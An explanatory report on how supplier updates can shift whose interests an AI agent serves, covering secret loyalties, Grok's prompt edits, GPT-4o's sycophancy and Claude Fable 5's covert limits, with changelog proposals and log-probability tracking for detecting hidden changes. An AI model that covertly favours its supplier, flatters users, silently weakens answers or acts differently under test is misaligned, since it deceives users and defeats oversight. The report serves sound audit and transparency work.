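# Disclosing and verifying what a supplier update changes in an AI agent's values

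## How a supplier update can change whose interests an AI agent serves

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a user, such as answering mail, booking travel, filing expenses and buying things. It relies on a language model, which the user rarely owns. The model usually runs on the computers of a supplier, a company that trains, hosts or updates the model and can change it at any time. An update is any change the supplier makes to the agent's weights, standing instructions, tools or settings. Suppliers release most updates to fix faults, cut costs or add abilities. But an update can also change, by design or by accident, what the agent does when the user wants one thing and the supplier, or somebody else with influence over the model, wants another. The user may have given the agent access to a mailbox and a payment card, yet often has little information about what changed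 beyond the supplier's account.

### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides an agent into a model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools the model can use, and the environment in which it runs. A slightly more detailed division helps show who can change each part.

The weights are the numbers, many billions in a large model, that training adjusts and the model uses to predict what comes next in a text. They hold the model's general habits. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the supplier places before every conversation, often where the user can't see them. Tools connect the model to mail, calendars, search engines and shops. They also determine what information reaches the model, so a search tool that ranks sellers affects which one is chosen before the model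 processes the results. Memory is what the agent carries over from earlier steps and sessions, such as the user's preferences and a record of past work. Settings cover the rest, including how long the model reasons before it answers and which version of the model handles a request.

The user can influence some of this. In Anthropic's own apps, users can switch tools on and off, and can set each kind of action to run freely, wait for approval or stay blocked. Much of what goes into memory also comes from the user. The supplier can change nearly everything else without any action by the user. It can swap the weights, rewrite the system prompt, reorder what a tool returns or alter how the software condenses memory. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, Liu (2026) uses "harness" for all the software between the model and the outside world.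 He argues that an evaluation should cover the model and harness together, because changing only the harness can change the outcome of the same task. He also warns that institutions without strong engineering teams may come to depend on hosted agents they can hardly inspect or modify.

A supplier can change how an agent behaves without touching the model's weights. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. On March 4 the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26 it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it at every later turn, so the agent worked with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps.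 On April 16 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies, and a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The company had tested the prompt change for weeks without noticing a problem, and its tests at first failed to reproduce what users were reporting. These changes affected only the quality of the agent's work, but a supplier that can overlook a fall in quality can presumably also overlook a shift in whom the agent favours, which fewer people test for.

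### A purchasing agent, its values and its loyalty

To illustrate favouring, suppose an agent buys supplies for a small office. Its user's only rule is to buy the cheapest offer that fits the description and arrives within three days. The agent compares five sellers, including Harbor, which the agent's supplier owns.

The agent's values are its stable tendencies, observable in its behaviour, to choose some outcomes over others. A principal is a person or organisation whose interests the agent advances, and loyalty is the tendency to put one principal's interests first when interests conflict. These definitions apply whether or not a language model wants anything.

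Only orders where the user's and the supplier's interests conflict can reveal whose interests the agent serves. If Harbor sells a box of paper for $21 and the next cheapest seller asks $24, an agent loyal to the user and an agent loyal to Harbor both buy from Harbor. If the prices are swapped, the first agent buys from the rival and the second still buys from Harbor. Even then, a single order proves little, since the agent may have misread a delivery date. The useful measure is how often the agent chooses Harbor when a rival's offer is better for the user, and whether that rate changed with the update. Suppose the old version did so in 2 of 100 such orders and the new one does so in 15. The office would probably never notice an extra $3 on an occasional box of paper, but Harbor has many thousands of such offices as customers and would notice the total.

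An agent can also favor one seller even when the user makes the final choice. It may leave a rival's offer off the shortlist, or mention late deliveries for every seller except the one it favors.

### Three routes to a changed loyalty

The rise from 2 to 15 could have come from an announced policy. The supplier might state, perhaps in its specification (the published document on how its models should behave), that the agent will now prefer Harbor whenever the prices are within 15% of each other. A user who dislikes the rule can object, switch it off if the supplier allows that, or leave. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for machine-learning researchers, calls such loyalties overt and holds that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with them.

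It could also be a side effect of training for something else. Say the supplier trained the new version on customer ratings, and Harbor happened to deliver fastest. The trainers wanted the model to favour speed, but it learned to favour the name "Harbor". Researchers have also found that training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can make it behave badly on questions that have nothing to do with code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Unlike a planted loyalty, this behaviour need not benefit anyone in particular.

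The change may also be a secret loyalty, which someone instils deliberately and does not disclose to users, operators or auditors. That person may be in the supplier's management, but may also be an employee acting alone or an intruder who has tampered with the training data. In the last two cases, the supplier's own disclosure can be honest but wrong. The behaviour may look the same as the accidental kind, affecting 15 orders in 100, but whoever instilled it has a reason to keep it out of any test an auditor is likely to run.

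Some real cases combine several routes. In June 2026 Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, the safety document that AI companies publish with a new model. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that a paragraph in the card disclosed that the model would weaken its answers to requests about frontier AI development without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter account of the release, the methods listed in the card included modified prompts, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activity while it runs) and light retraining. Even people who had read about the policy in the card could not tell from an answer whether the policy had affected it.

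Anthropic said in the card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that it added the limit out of concern about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Some critics thought Anthropic was hobbling its competitors. The day after the release, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limit visible. In an explanation reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), it said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it, while an invisible one could be narrower and ship sooner. Even if the motive was caution, this can still count as a conflict in which the model put its supplier's aims ahead of the user's.

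### Grok in 2025

The fullest public record of such changes concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed it once people pointed it out (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). Of the recorded changes to Grok, this is the clearest example of an update that protected the supplier's owner at the expense of users who wanted an accurate answer. Users were able to find the instruction because xAI had left the prompt open to view.

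On May 14 Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a picture of a dog. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change bypassed the company's review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI promised to make its reviews stricter, set up a 24-hour monitoring team and publish its system prompts on GitHub. A day after the change Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), the deliberate edit on South Africa may have accidentally caused this too, because Grok had reportedly received a general instruction to be sceptical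 of mainstream narratives.

The prompts xAI published for Grok turned out to be an incomplete record. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that late on July 7 an update to other code fed Grok outdated instructions. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, and the update stayed live for 16 hours. By removing and testing lines, xAI's team identified the ones responsible, including one about not being afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". The team said these lines had made Grok echo the leanings of whoever it was replying to (quoted in Willison, 2025). This change in values had no obvious beneficiary. Willison later looked for the "politically correct" line in xAI's published prompt history and did not find it.

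Grok 4 came out the same week. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking the model from a paid account for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The reasoning shown on his screen included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, and Grok answered "Israel". Two other people had seen the same kind of search. When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran several searches and produced a long comparison of both sides.

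Grok's system prompt, which it readily repeated, did not mention Musk and called for sources representing all parties to a controversy. Willison guessed that the model had learned in training that it was Grok, made by xAI, and that Musk owned xAI, so when asked for "your" opinion it looked up Musk's. He thought the behaviour was probably unintended. On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation and added a line to the prompt requiring independent analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) quotes an earlier version of the fix, in which the prompt already stated that the behaviour was not the desired policy and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". xAI therefore also attributed the behaviour to the model and used an instruction as a temporary fix.

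Somebody wrote the February and May instructions deliberately. The claim that this person acted alone comes only from xAI, which did not name anyone. For Grok 4, xAI's explanation is plausible, and an outsider had reached it first. The behaviour came and went with the wording, which fits an unplanned habit better than a rule. Still, the explanation has not been independently confirmed. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that xAI had published no system card at the launch and did not answer reporters' questions.

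There is better evidence that xAI steered Grok's politics in general. The New York Times put 41 political questions from the research organisation NORC to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. By July 11, the answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, and a business version without those prompts answered more neutrally. Some of the changes followed public complaints by Musk. These results suggest that xAI made an editorial choice in the prompts. The test varied only the prompt, so it could not show whether anyone trained Grok 4 to consult its owner. Something other than the prompt may also have changed Grok's answers. In April 2025, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt was the same. The Decoder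 suspected retraining or some other control, but a chatbot that searches live posts can also change its answers when the posts change.

### Who can look at what

How much someone can learn about an update depends on their access. Every user has at least black-box access, which means they can ask the agent questions and watch what it does. That was enough to catch Grok 4 searching for Musk's posts, partly because xAI displayed some of the model's reasoning. The owner of the purchasing agent can likewise replay old orders and count how often the agent chooses Harbor.

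Token probabilities can reveal changes that an agent's final answers hide. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every candidate. The agent might name a rival as the best seller both before and after an update, even though the probability of "Harbor" in that position rose from 2% to 40%. Developers who connect to a model through a programming interface can sometimes see these probabilities, but people who use an app generally cannot. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) note in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that only a fraction of public interfaces return them, and that suppliers often modify models without notice.

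White-box access lets someone inspect a model's weights and its internal activity as it runs. The supplier has this access, and an outside auditor can have it if the supplier agrees. For an open-weight model, the supplier publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable computers has it. White-box access does not automatically include the system prompt or the tools. An auditor who had received only Grok's weights in February 2025 would have missed the line protecting Musk, which ordinary users found by reading the system prompt.

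Training records are the data, the scoring rules and the logs of who changed what. The supplier normally keeps these records, even when it publishes the weights. They are also the most likely place to find evidence of intent. Inspectors might find from the weights that the new purchasing agent favours Harbor, and the records might then show whether the cause was a reward for fast delivery or fake reviews that someone secretly added to the data. However, an insider who could add the reviews may also have been able to delete the log entry that recorded the change.

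## What a value changelog should disclose, and what suppliers publish now

A value changelog is a dated record of how the supplier intended each update to change an agent's values and what changes its tests found. Because suppliers normally keep their training records to themselves, a changelog would often be the first evidence a user sees about an update. OpenAI and Anthropic instead publish release notes, specifications and system cards, each of which contains part of this information. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's ChatGPT shows how much these documents can leave out.

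### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. According to that day's entry in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the new version would be better at choosing when to save memories and at science and mathematics. OpenAI had also made "subtle changes to the way it responds", meant to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations.

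OpenAI wrote a week later, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the updated model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

In its first, short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It described the mechanism in a second explanation. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main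 signal limiting sycophancy.

The update looked good in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' response. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the measures it uses in A/B tests. The update had trained the model to earn those ratings, so good ratings were weak evidence that the change was good for users.

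This was a change in values in the sense used here, because the model now chose more often to please the user over giving a sound answer. Neither account suggests that anyone intended it. OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little. It promised to announce future updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not" and to explain their known limitations. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a change of personality, as grounds for stopping a release.

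Outsiders would have benefited a good deal from two more lines in the April entry, one saying that user ratings now counted in training and the other that nobody had tested for sycophancy. Anyone with an account could then have tested for it by asking the new version for an opinion on a bad business plan.

### The fields of a useful entry

An entry should begin with a **version identifier** that points to one fixed snapshot. An alias, which the supplier can point at a different snapshot, isn't enough, because a complaint filed in June and a test run in July under the same alias may concern different models. Even a proper model name can be ambiguous. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on August 6, 2026, the older version stayed in use under the same name in Codex, its programming agent, and in ChatGPT Work, its agent for longer tasks. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*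 (2026), distinguishes the two versions by month. Someone who read the August results and then used ChatGPT Work would have been using the July model.

A changelog entry should name the **component changed** so that readers know where to look. OpenAI did this well in its developer *Changelog* on February 3, 2026, reporting that GPT-5.2 now ran about 40% faster and that "Model and model weights are unchanged." If the system prompt changed, the entry should include the old and new wording. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a change to the prompt behind GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality, but described the intended tone in the notice without printing the prompt. If a tool changed, the entry should describe any new ranking rule.

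A changelog should list the **reason** for a change and the **intended change** separately. "Customers complained about late deliveries" is a reason, while "The agent will choose sellers with fewer late deliveries, at the same price" is an intended change. A test can prove the second statement wrong, but it can't refute a promise of more natural answers. OpenAI came fairly close to a good entry in February 2026, when it explained that on January 10 it had shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time at two settings because users preferred faster replies, and that it had shortened a third by mistake. The notice includes dates and says the mistake has been corrected, but it appeared 25 days after the first change and gives no figures for how far thinking time fell.

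Suppliers should report the **measured change** with the name of the test, the number of cases, the results for the old and new versions, and a range of uncertainty. They should measure the finished release, because the changes to GPT-4o had passed separately but caused trouble when OpenAI combined them. Results also depend on the model's settings. In the August card, OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning effort because most people use the model that way, so the results are less informative for people who use higher effort.

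Disclosing **known side effects** lets users work out whether an update affects them. In September 2026 OpenAI repaired a fault that had degraded image understanding in two of its models. Its *Changelog* advised developers who use images to rerun their evaluations and retry affected work. Developers can use that advice even if they don't understand the fault.

A separate field should cover any change that touches the supplier's own interests, including changes to how the agent treats the supplier's products, owners, partners, competitors and critics, and anything that raises the supplier's revenue at the user's expense. If the supplier knows of no such change, it should say so in the field and list the tests it ran. Unlike an empty field, a statement such as "none found in 400 orders" gives an auditor a claim to test and makes somebody answerable if it proves false.

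The entry should also identify **who authorised the update**. A job title is enough for the public, but an auditor needs the name and the approval record. If an agent's behaviour changes without a matching approval, the cause may be an accident or someone bypassing the review. xAI alleged such a bypass in the case of the edit that made Grok talk about South Africa.

Finally, a changelog should disclose **what the supplier did not test**. A company may resist this because it looks like an admission of carelessness. But this field takes the least work to fill in, and it would have been the most useful one for the GPT-4o update.

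### Four real disclosures, field by field

The table compares four of OpenAI's disclosures from 2026. The first announces a change to the company's specification, the Model Spec. The second is a release note for GPT-5.5 Instant, which was then ChatGPT's default model. The third concerns `chat-latest`, an alias developers can use to access the model ChatGPT is using. The fourth is the August system card.

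| Field | Model Spec notice, Aug 18 | GPT-5.5 Instant note, May 28 | `chat-latest` entry, Aug 6 | System card, Aug 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Date, link to current text | Model name and date | Alias only | Model name and month |
| Component | The specification | Model, part not given; canvas tool removed | Snapshot behind the alias | New models; safeguards carried over |
| Reason | Clarity, outdated guidance | Better style and quality | Not given | More capable model, wider access |
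| Intended change | List of topics | Easier to read, fewer long or bulleted answers | Not given | Mostly in general terms |
| Measured change | Not given | Not given | Not given | Old and new compared on many tests |
| Side effects | Not given | Loss of canvas | Not given | Worse result on a self-harm test, among others |
| Supplier's interests | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Authorised by | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
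| Not tested | Not given | Not given | Not given | Some omissions, with reasons |

Of the documents suppliers publish now, the system card discloses by far the most. OpenAI compared the new GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in ChatGPT and reported that the new model did worse, by a statistically significant margin, in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI also said that it saw no increase in bad responses when it tried the model with real users, and that it would investigate why the results differed. The new model also did worse than the old one in two categories of forbidden content, gore and sexual material, but it made roughly 60% fewer factual errors on three sets of difficult questions.

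OpenAI also lists several gaps in its testing and gives its reasons, so readers can judge those decisions for themselves. It skipped one biology test because two others had already settled the outcome under its rules. It did not test whether the model could speed up AI research, citing the model's similarity to the July version. It ran the cybersecurity tests on near-final versions, saying that no later training had aimed to improve those skills.

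None of the tests in the card measures whether the model favours OpenAI. The nearest are the prompt injection tests, in which text meant to make the model disobey the user is hidden in a tool's output. These measure how well the model resists a third party's instructions, not any preference OpenAI may have trained into it.

People who read only the ordinary release notes learned much less. The August 6 entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* mentions "more reliable facts, more focused answers" and a slider for thinking time, but omits the result on self-harm. On June 24, OpenAI had updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give better answers to people making decisions or shopping. The model would draw more on the user's location and combine product recommendations with information about businesses. For anyone who relies on an agent to buy things, this was among the more important updates of the year.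 OpenAI described it in a few paragraphs, without giving test results, known limitations or any information about which sellers gained. The developer changelog for that day records only that the alias had moved, and the *Model Release Notes* have no entry for the update.

OpenAI has therefore kept half of its 2025 promise. It now announces small updates, but the only known limitation disclosed in the notes of May 28 and June 24 is the loss of a feature.

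Anthropic's constitution, a long document that the company rewrote in January 2026, describes the character it wants Claude to have. The document is strongest on how Claude should treat the supplier's interests. Claude should consider legal, financial and reputational harm that its own conduct could cause Anthropic, but otherwise give the company's interests no special weight when it informs or advises people. A tester could check each new version against that standard. The constitution does not report how any particular version behaves, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that training is imperfect. A reader of the January text alone would not have known about the covert limits on Claude Fable 5 in June.

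### Why a specification and a model can change separately

OpenAI warns in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a revised specification may not reflect a change in the model. The Model Spec describes how OpenAI's models should behave, usually at some point between the present and three months ahead, and training may lag behind it. Training can also teach a model something that contradicts the document, or a model can learn the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. OpenAI treats any such mismatch it finds as a serious bug, and may fix it by changing the model or by revising the specification to match the model's existing behaviour.

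In its notice of August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had removed outdated guidance written for models that did not yet reason before answering. This edit probably changed the Spec's text without changing how models behave. The March essay explains how such guidance becomes outdated. The Spec used to advise models to show their work on hard calculations, but newer models learn to do so in training without the advice. The same notice also announces a new section, "Be clear about capabilities and limits", which might well accompany a real change in behavior. OpenAI does not indicate in the notice which edits come with a change in behavior and which affect only the text.

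Conversely, GPT-4o became more sycophantic after an update in April 2025, even though the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. A user who compared the Spec before and after the update would have found nothing to explain the change. The Spec also covers only the model, not memory, monitoring or other parts of the product.

Someone has to run the same tests on the model before and after an update to connect changes in the text to changes in behaviour. OpenAI has published one such set, Model Spec Evals, which is meant to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that compliance has risen from model to model, but says the comparison slightly favours newer models because it judges older ones by policies written later.

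OpenAI makes two commitments in the Spec that bear directly on loyalty. It promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. In a section called "No other objectives", added in September 2025, it also commits to optimising answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on site that does the user no good. These are valuable promises about intent. An outsider can measure whether ChatGPT favours OpenAI's products, but would need internal records to prove a breach, because accidental bias would break neither commitment.

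OpenAI no longer writes a blog post for every revision of the Spec, but it publishes successive versions in a public repository, where anyone can compare them line by line. This comparison is useful because OpenAI's notices don't describe every change. The August 18 notice, for example, ends with "a few other small changes and copy edits". According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, another revision on October 29 gave clearer guidance on five core values, human intent and oversight.

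### What the law requires

Laws on advanced AI already require some suppliers to report on modified models, but mostly to prevent disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report includes details such as the release date, languages, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines by events such as more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. These summaries need not cover smaller failures, such as an agent overpaying for paper by $3.

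SB 53 contains one rule that resembles a changelog. A large developer that makes a material change to its safety framework, the document on how it manages catastrophic risk, must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. California could apply the same rule to specifications, but does not now. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows SB 53 as amended and shares its focus on catastrophic risk.

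The European Union's AI Act addresses values more directly. It requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation that covers the main design choices, the reasons for them and "what the model is designed to optimise for". For the purchasing agent, this could include a reward for fast delivery. Providers give this documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Companies that build on the model receive a shorter set, and ordinary users receive neither.

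The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice also requires signatories to send the AI Office a report on the most powerful models. The report must include the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and its system prompt. Signatories must update the report when a change undermines their earlier case that the risks were acceptable. A modest commercial bias would probably not require an update, and the public sees at most a summary of the report.

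None of these rules requires a supplier to tell the office in the example that an update has made its agent favour Harbor. A false statement in a voluntary changelog might still break general consumer law, such as the American ban on deceptive trade practices. Silence is harder to challenge, which is another reason to ask for a written statement on the supplier's interests.

### Suppliers' reasons for saying less

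The most serious objection is security, because a list of untested behaviours shows attackers where to look, and a precise description of a safeguard helps people get around it. Anthropic defended its hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 partly on these grounds. But users mainly need to know that a limit exists, which requests it affects and whether it changed their answer. The supplier can keep the trigger secret and show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. SB 53 similarly lets developers black out sensitive passages if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

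Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding a value changelog. A competitor might learn something from the exact weight of each reward signal or from the training data, but the changelog doesn't have to include either. OpenAI makes the same distinction when it calls the Model Spec "an interface, not an implementation". In May 2025, after the GPT-4o episode, it also disclosed that it had begun to train on thumbs-up ratings, without giving the formula. It could presumably have disclosed this in April.

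The number of changes also makes disclosure difficult. A model may change in many small ways between two versions, and tests cover only what their designers thought of. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that it would like to tell users exactly how a new GPT-4o differed, but that measuring and describing such differences was still a research problem. That was a fair point and to some extent still is. Important changes are also already easy to miss in release notes. OpenAI's notes for ChatGPT list a change to how the product ranks plugins among entries on faster loading and the width of generated images.

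However, OpenAI has given the best reply to this argument. After the rollback, it concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch." A year later, it wrote in *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) that small improvements make a big difference in a model that hundreds of millions of people use every day. The same must hold for small deteriorations. A supplier can run one fixed set of tests on every release, publish all the results in a file for auditors, and show users only the changes that exceed a threshold it announced beforehand. This would still miss changes the tests do not cover, so the entry needs its last field.

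### A sample entry for the purchasing agent

The following entry and all its figures are invented. The entry describes the accidental version of the Harbor case, in which the supplier set out to reduce late deliveries.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | `office-buyer-2026-09-14`, replacing `office-buyer-2026-07-02` |
| Component changed | Weights. System prompt, tools and settings are the same. |
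| Reason | Customers complained about late deliveries. |
| Intended change | Among equally cheap offers, choose sellers that deliver on time. |
| Measured change | Late deliveries in 400 simulated orders fell from 36 to 20, a drop of 4 percentage points (95% interval: 0.5 to 7.5). |
| Known side effect | In 400 orders where a rival had the better offer, the agent chose Harbor 8 times before the update and 60 times after, a rise of 13 points (95% interval: 9 to 17). With Harbor's name replaced by that of an unrelated seller, the new version made the same mistake 9 times. |
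| Supplier's interests | We own Harbor, and this side effect increases its sales. No instruction or training target mentioned Harbor. |
| Authorised by | Head of model releases, September 11; reviewer outside the retail business, September 12 |
| Not tested | Orders above $500; languages other than English; shortlists from which the user chooses; whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
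| What users can do | Require approval for every Harbor order, or keep the July version until December 14. |

This entry shows the office that the benefit it was promised may be as small as half a percentage point, while the bias towards Harbor is almost certainly real and at least 9 points. The result with the changed name suggests that the model is reacting to the name "Harbor" and not to anything in the offers. The office can check for similar figures by replaying some of its own past orders, and an auditor can ask for the 400 test orders and repeat the whole comparison.

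The statement that no training target mentioned Harbor is harder to check, because checking it requires the training records. A supplier could also make the statement in good faith and be wrong, if one of its own employees had deceived it.

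## Checking which model is running and where it came from

A test result in a changelog helps the office with the purchasing agent only if the supplier then serves the version it tested. The office's own test results also stop being useful if the model changes afterward.

Such mix-ups happen without bad intent. After Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its own apps sent any prompt flagged by a safety filter to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task.

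### What pinning a snapshot fixes

A developer pins a model by requesting a snapshot by its exact name instead of using an alias. The supplier's ordinary model updates then don't reach the agent until the developer changes the name. Whether a name refers to a fixed snapshot isn't always obvious. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a fixed snapshot, because Anthropic had stopped putting dates in its names. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists `gpt-5.6` as an alias and `gpt-5.6-sol`, also undated, as the snapshot.

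Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a fixed model name. The promise does not cover the infrastructure around the model, such as the router that directs requests, the safety classifiers that screen them and the sampling logic that picks each token. If a pinned model starts to behave differently, Anthropic considers a change in this infrastructure the most likely cause. Pinning the weights also does not stop a supplier from changing the system prompt or tools of an agent it runs itself, so the purchasing agent's search tool could still start to list Harbor first.

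Even when a request is pinned to one model, another may answer it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that developers can ask Anthropic to retry a refused request on another model. The response includes the name of the model that answered, and later requests in that conversation may go straight to the substitute for about an hour. Anthropic does not publish its default substitutes for each model. A tester should therefore save the model name with every answer, not just once at the start.

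Even a complete record of model names would probably not have revealed Anthropic's covert limits on requests about frontier AI development. According to the original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), Claude Fable 5 would not pass these requests to a different model, so the model name on the response would presumably have stayed the same.

Snapshots also expire. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but sometimes only two weeks for previews. It may give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. On June 11, 2026, it announced that `gpt-5-2025-08-07` would shut down on December 11 and recommended `gpt-5.6-sol` as the replacement. Pinning thus gives users time to compare two versions but doesn't entitle them to keep the old one. After a snapshot shuts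 down, nobody outside OpenAI can query it unless a developer has arranged dedicated capacity, which the company offers in some cases. Users who want to compare versions later therefore need to save the old version's answers while it still runs.

### Log-probability tracking

A supplier could still change a pinned model without telling anyone. An outsider can look for such a change by sampling the model's answers on two dates and comparing them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test, which counts the positions at which two answers differ and checks whether answers from different samples differ more than answers within the same sample. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that claimed to offer Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Each run needs tens of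 thousands of tokens, so repeating the test every hour is expensive.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made frequent checks much cheaper by reading token probabilities instead of whole answers. They send the model the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities) of the likeliest candidates. Identical requests return slightly different numbers, because the supplier processes them alongside other users' requests and on different chips. So the researchers repeat the query, average the log probability of each token over one window of time, and do the same for a second window. If a₁ to aₙ are the averages for n tokens in the first window and b₁ to bₙ those in the second, the test statistic is

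S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Suppose three tokens average −0.5, −1.6 and −3.0 in the first window, and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.3 in the second. The differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so S is 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is more than noise, the tester mixes the responses from both windows, splits them at random into two new groups and computes S again, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If five of a thousand splits give 0.2 or more, an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large about once in 200 tests.

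An arbitrary query such as "x" works because ordinary fine-tuning (further training on new examples) adjusts nearly all of a model's weights. Training the purchasing agent to favour Harbor would also slightly change what it predicts after "x". The tester therefore doesn't have to guess what changed, which helps if somebody is hiding the change.

Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking and other methods on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models, with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They scored each method by how often it would rank a changed model above an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915, a test with 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and model equality testing scored 0.670. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking, $332 with the algebra questions, and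 $146 with model equality testing.

Log-probability tracking could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but every method did poorly at detecting LoRA, a cheaper kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. In the smallest model tested, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step. Someone planting a loyalty might well use LoRA to save money, though they would probably need to train harder than the researchers did in this test.

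The researchers also monitored 189 commercial endpoints, each a model served by one supplier, for more than four months. Most of the suppliers were hosting models that other companies had trained. An hourly test with the usual 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year at each endpoint, so the researchers counted a change only if S between two neighbouring 24-hour windows exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

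| Supplier | Endpoints | Suspected changes | Changes per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 14 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 18 | 6 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 4 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 36 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 71 | 11 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 0 |

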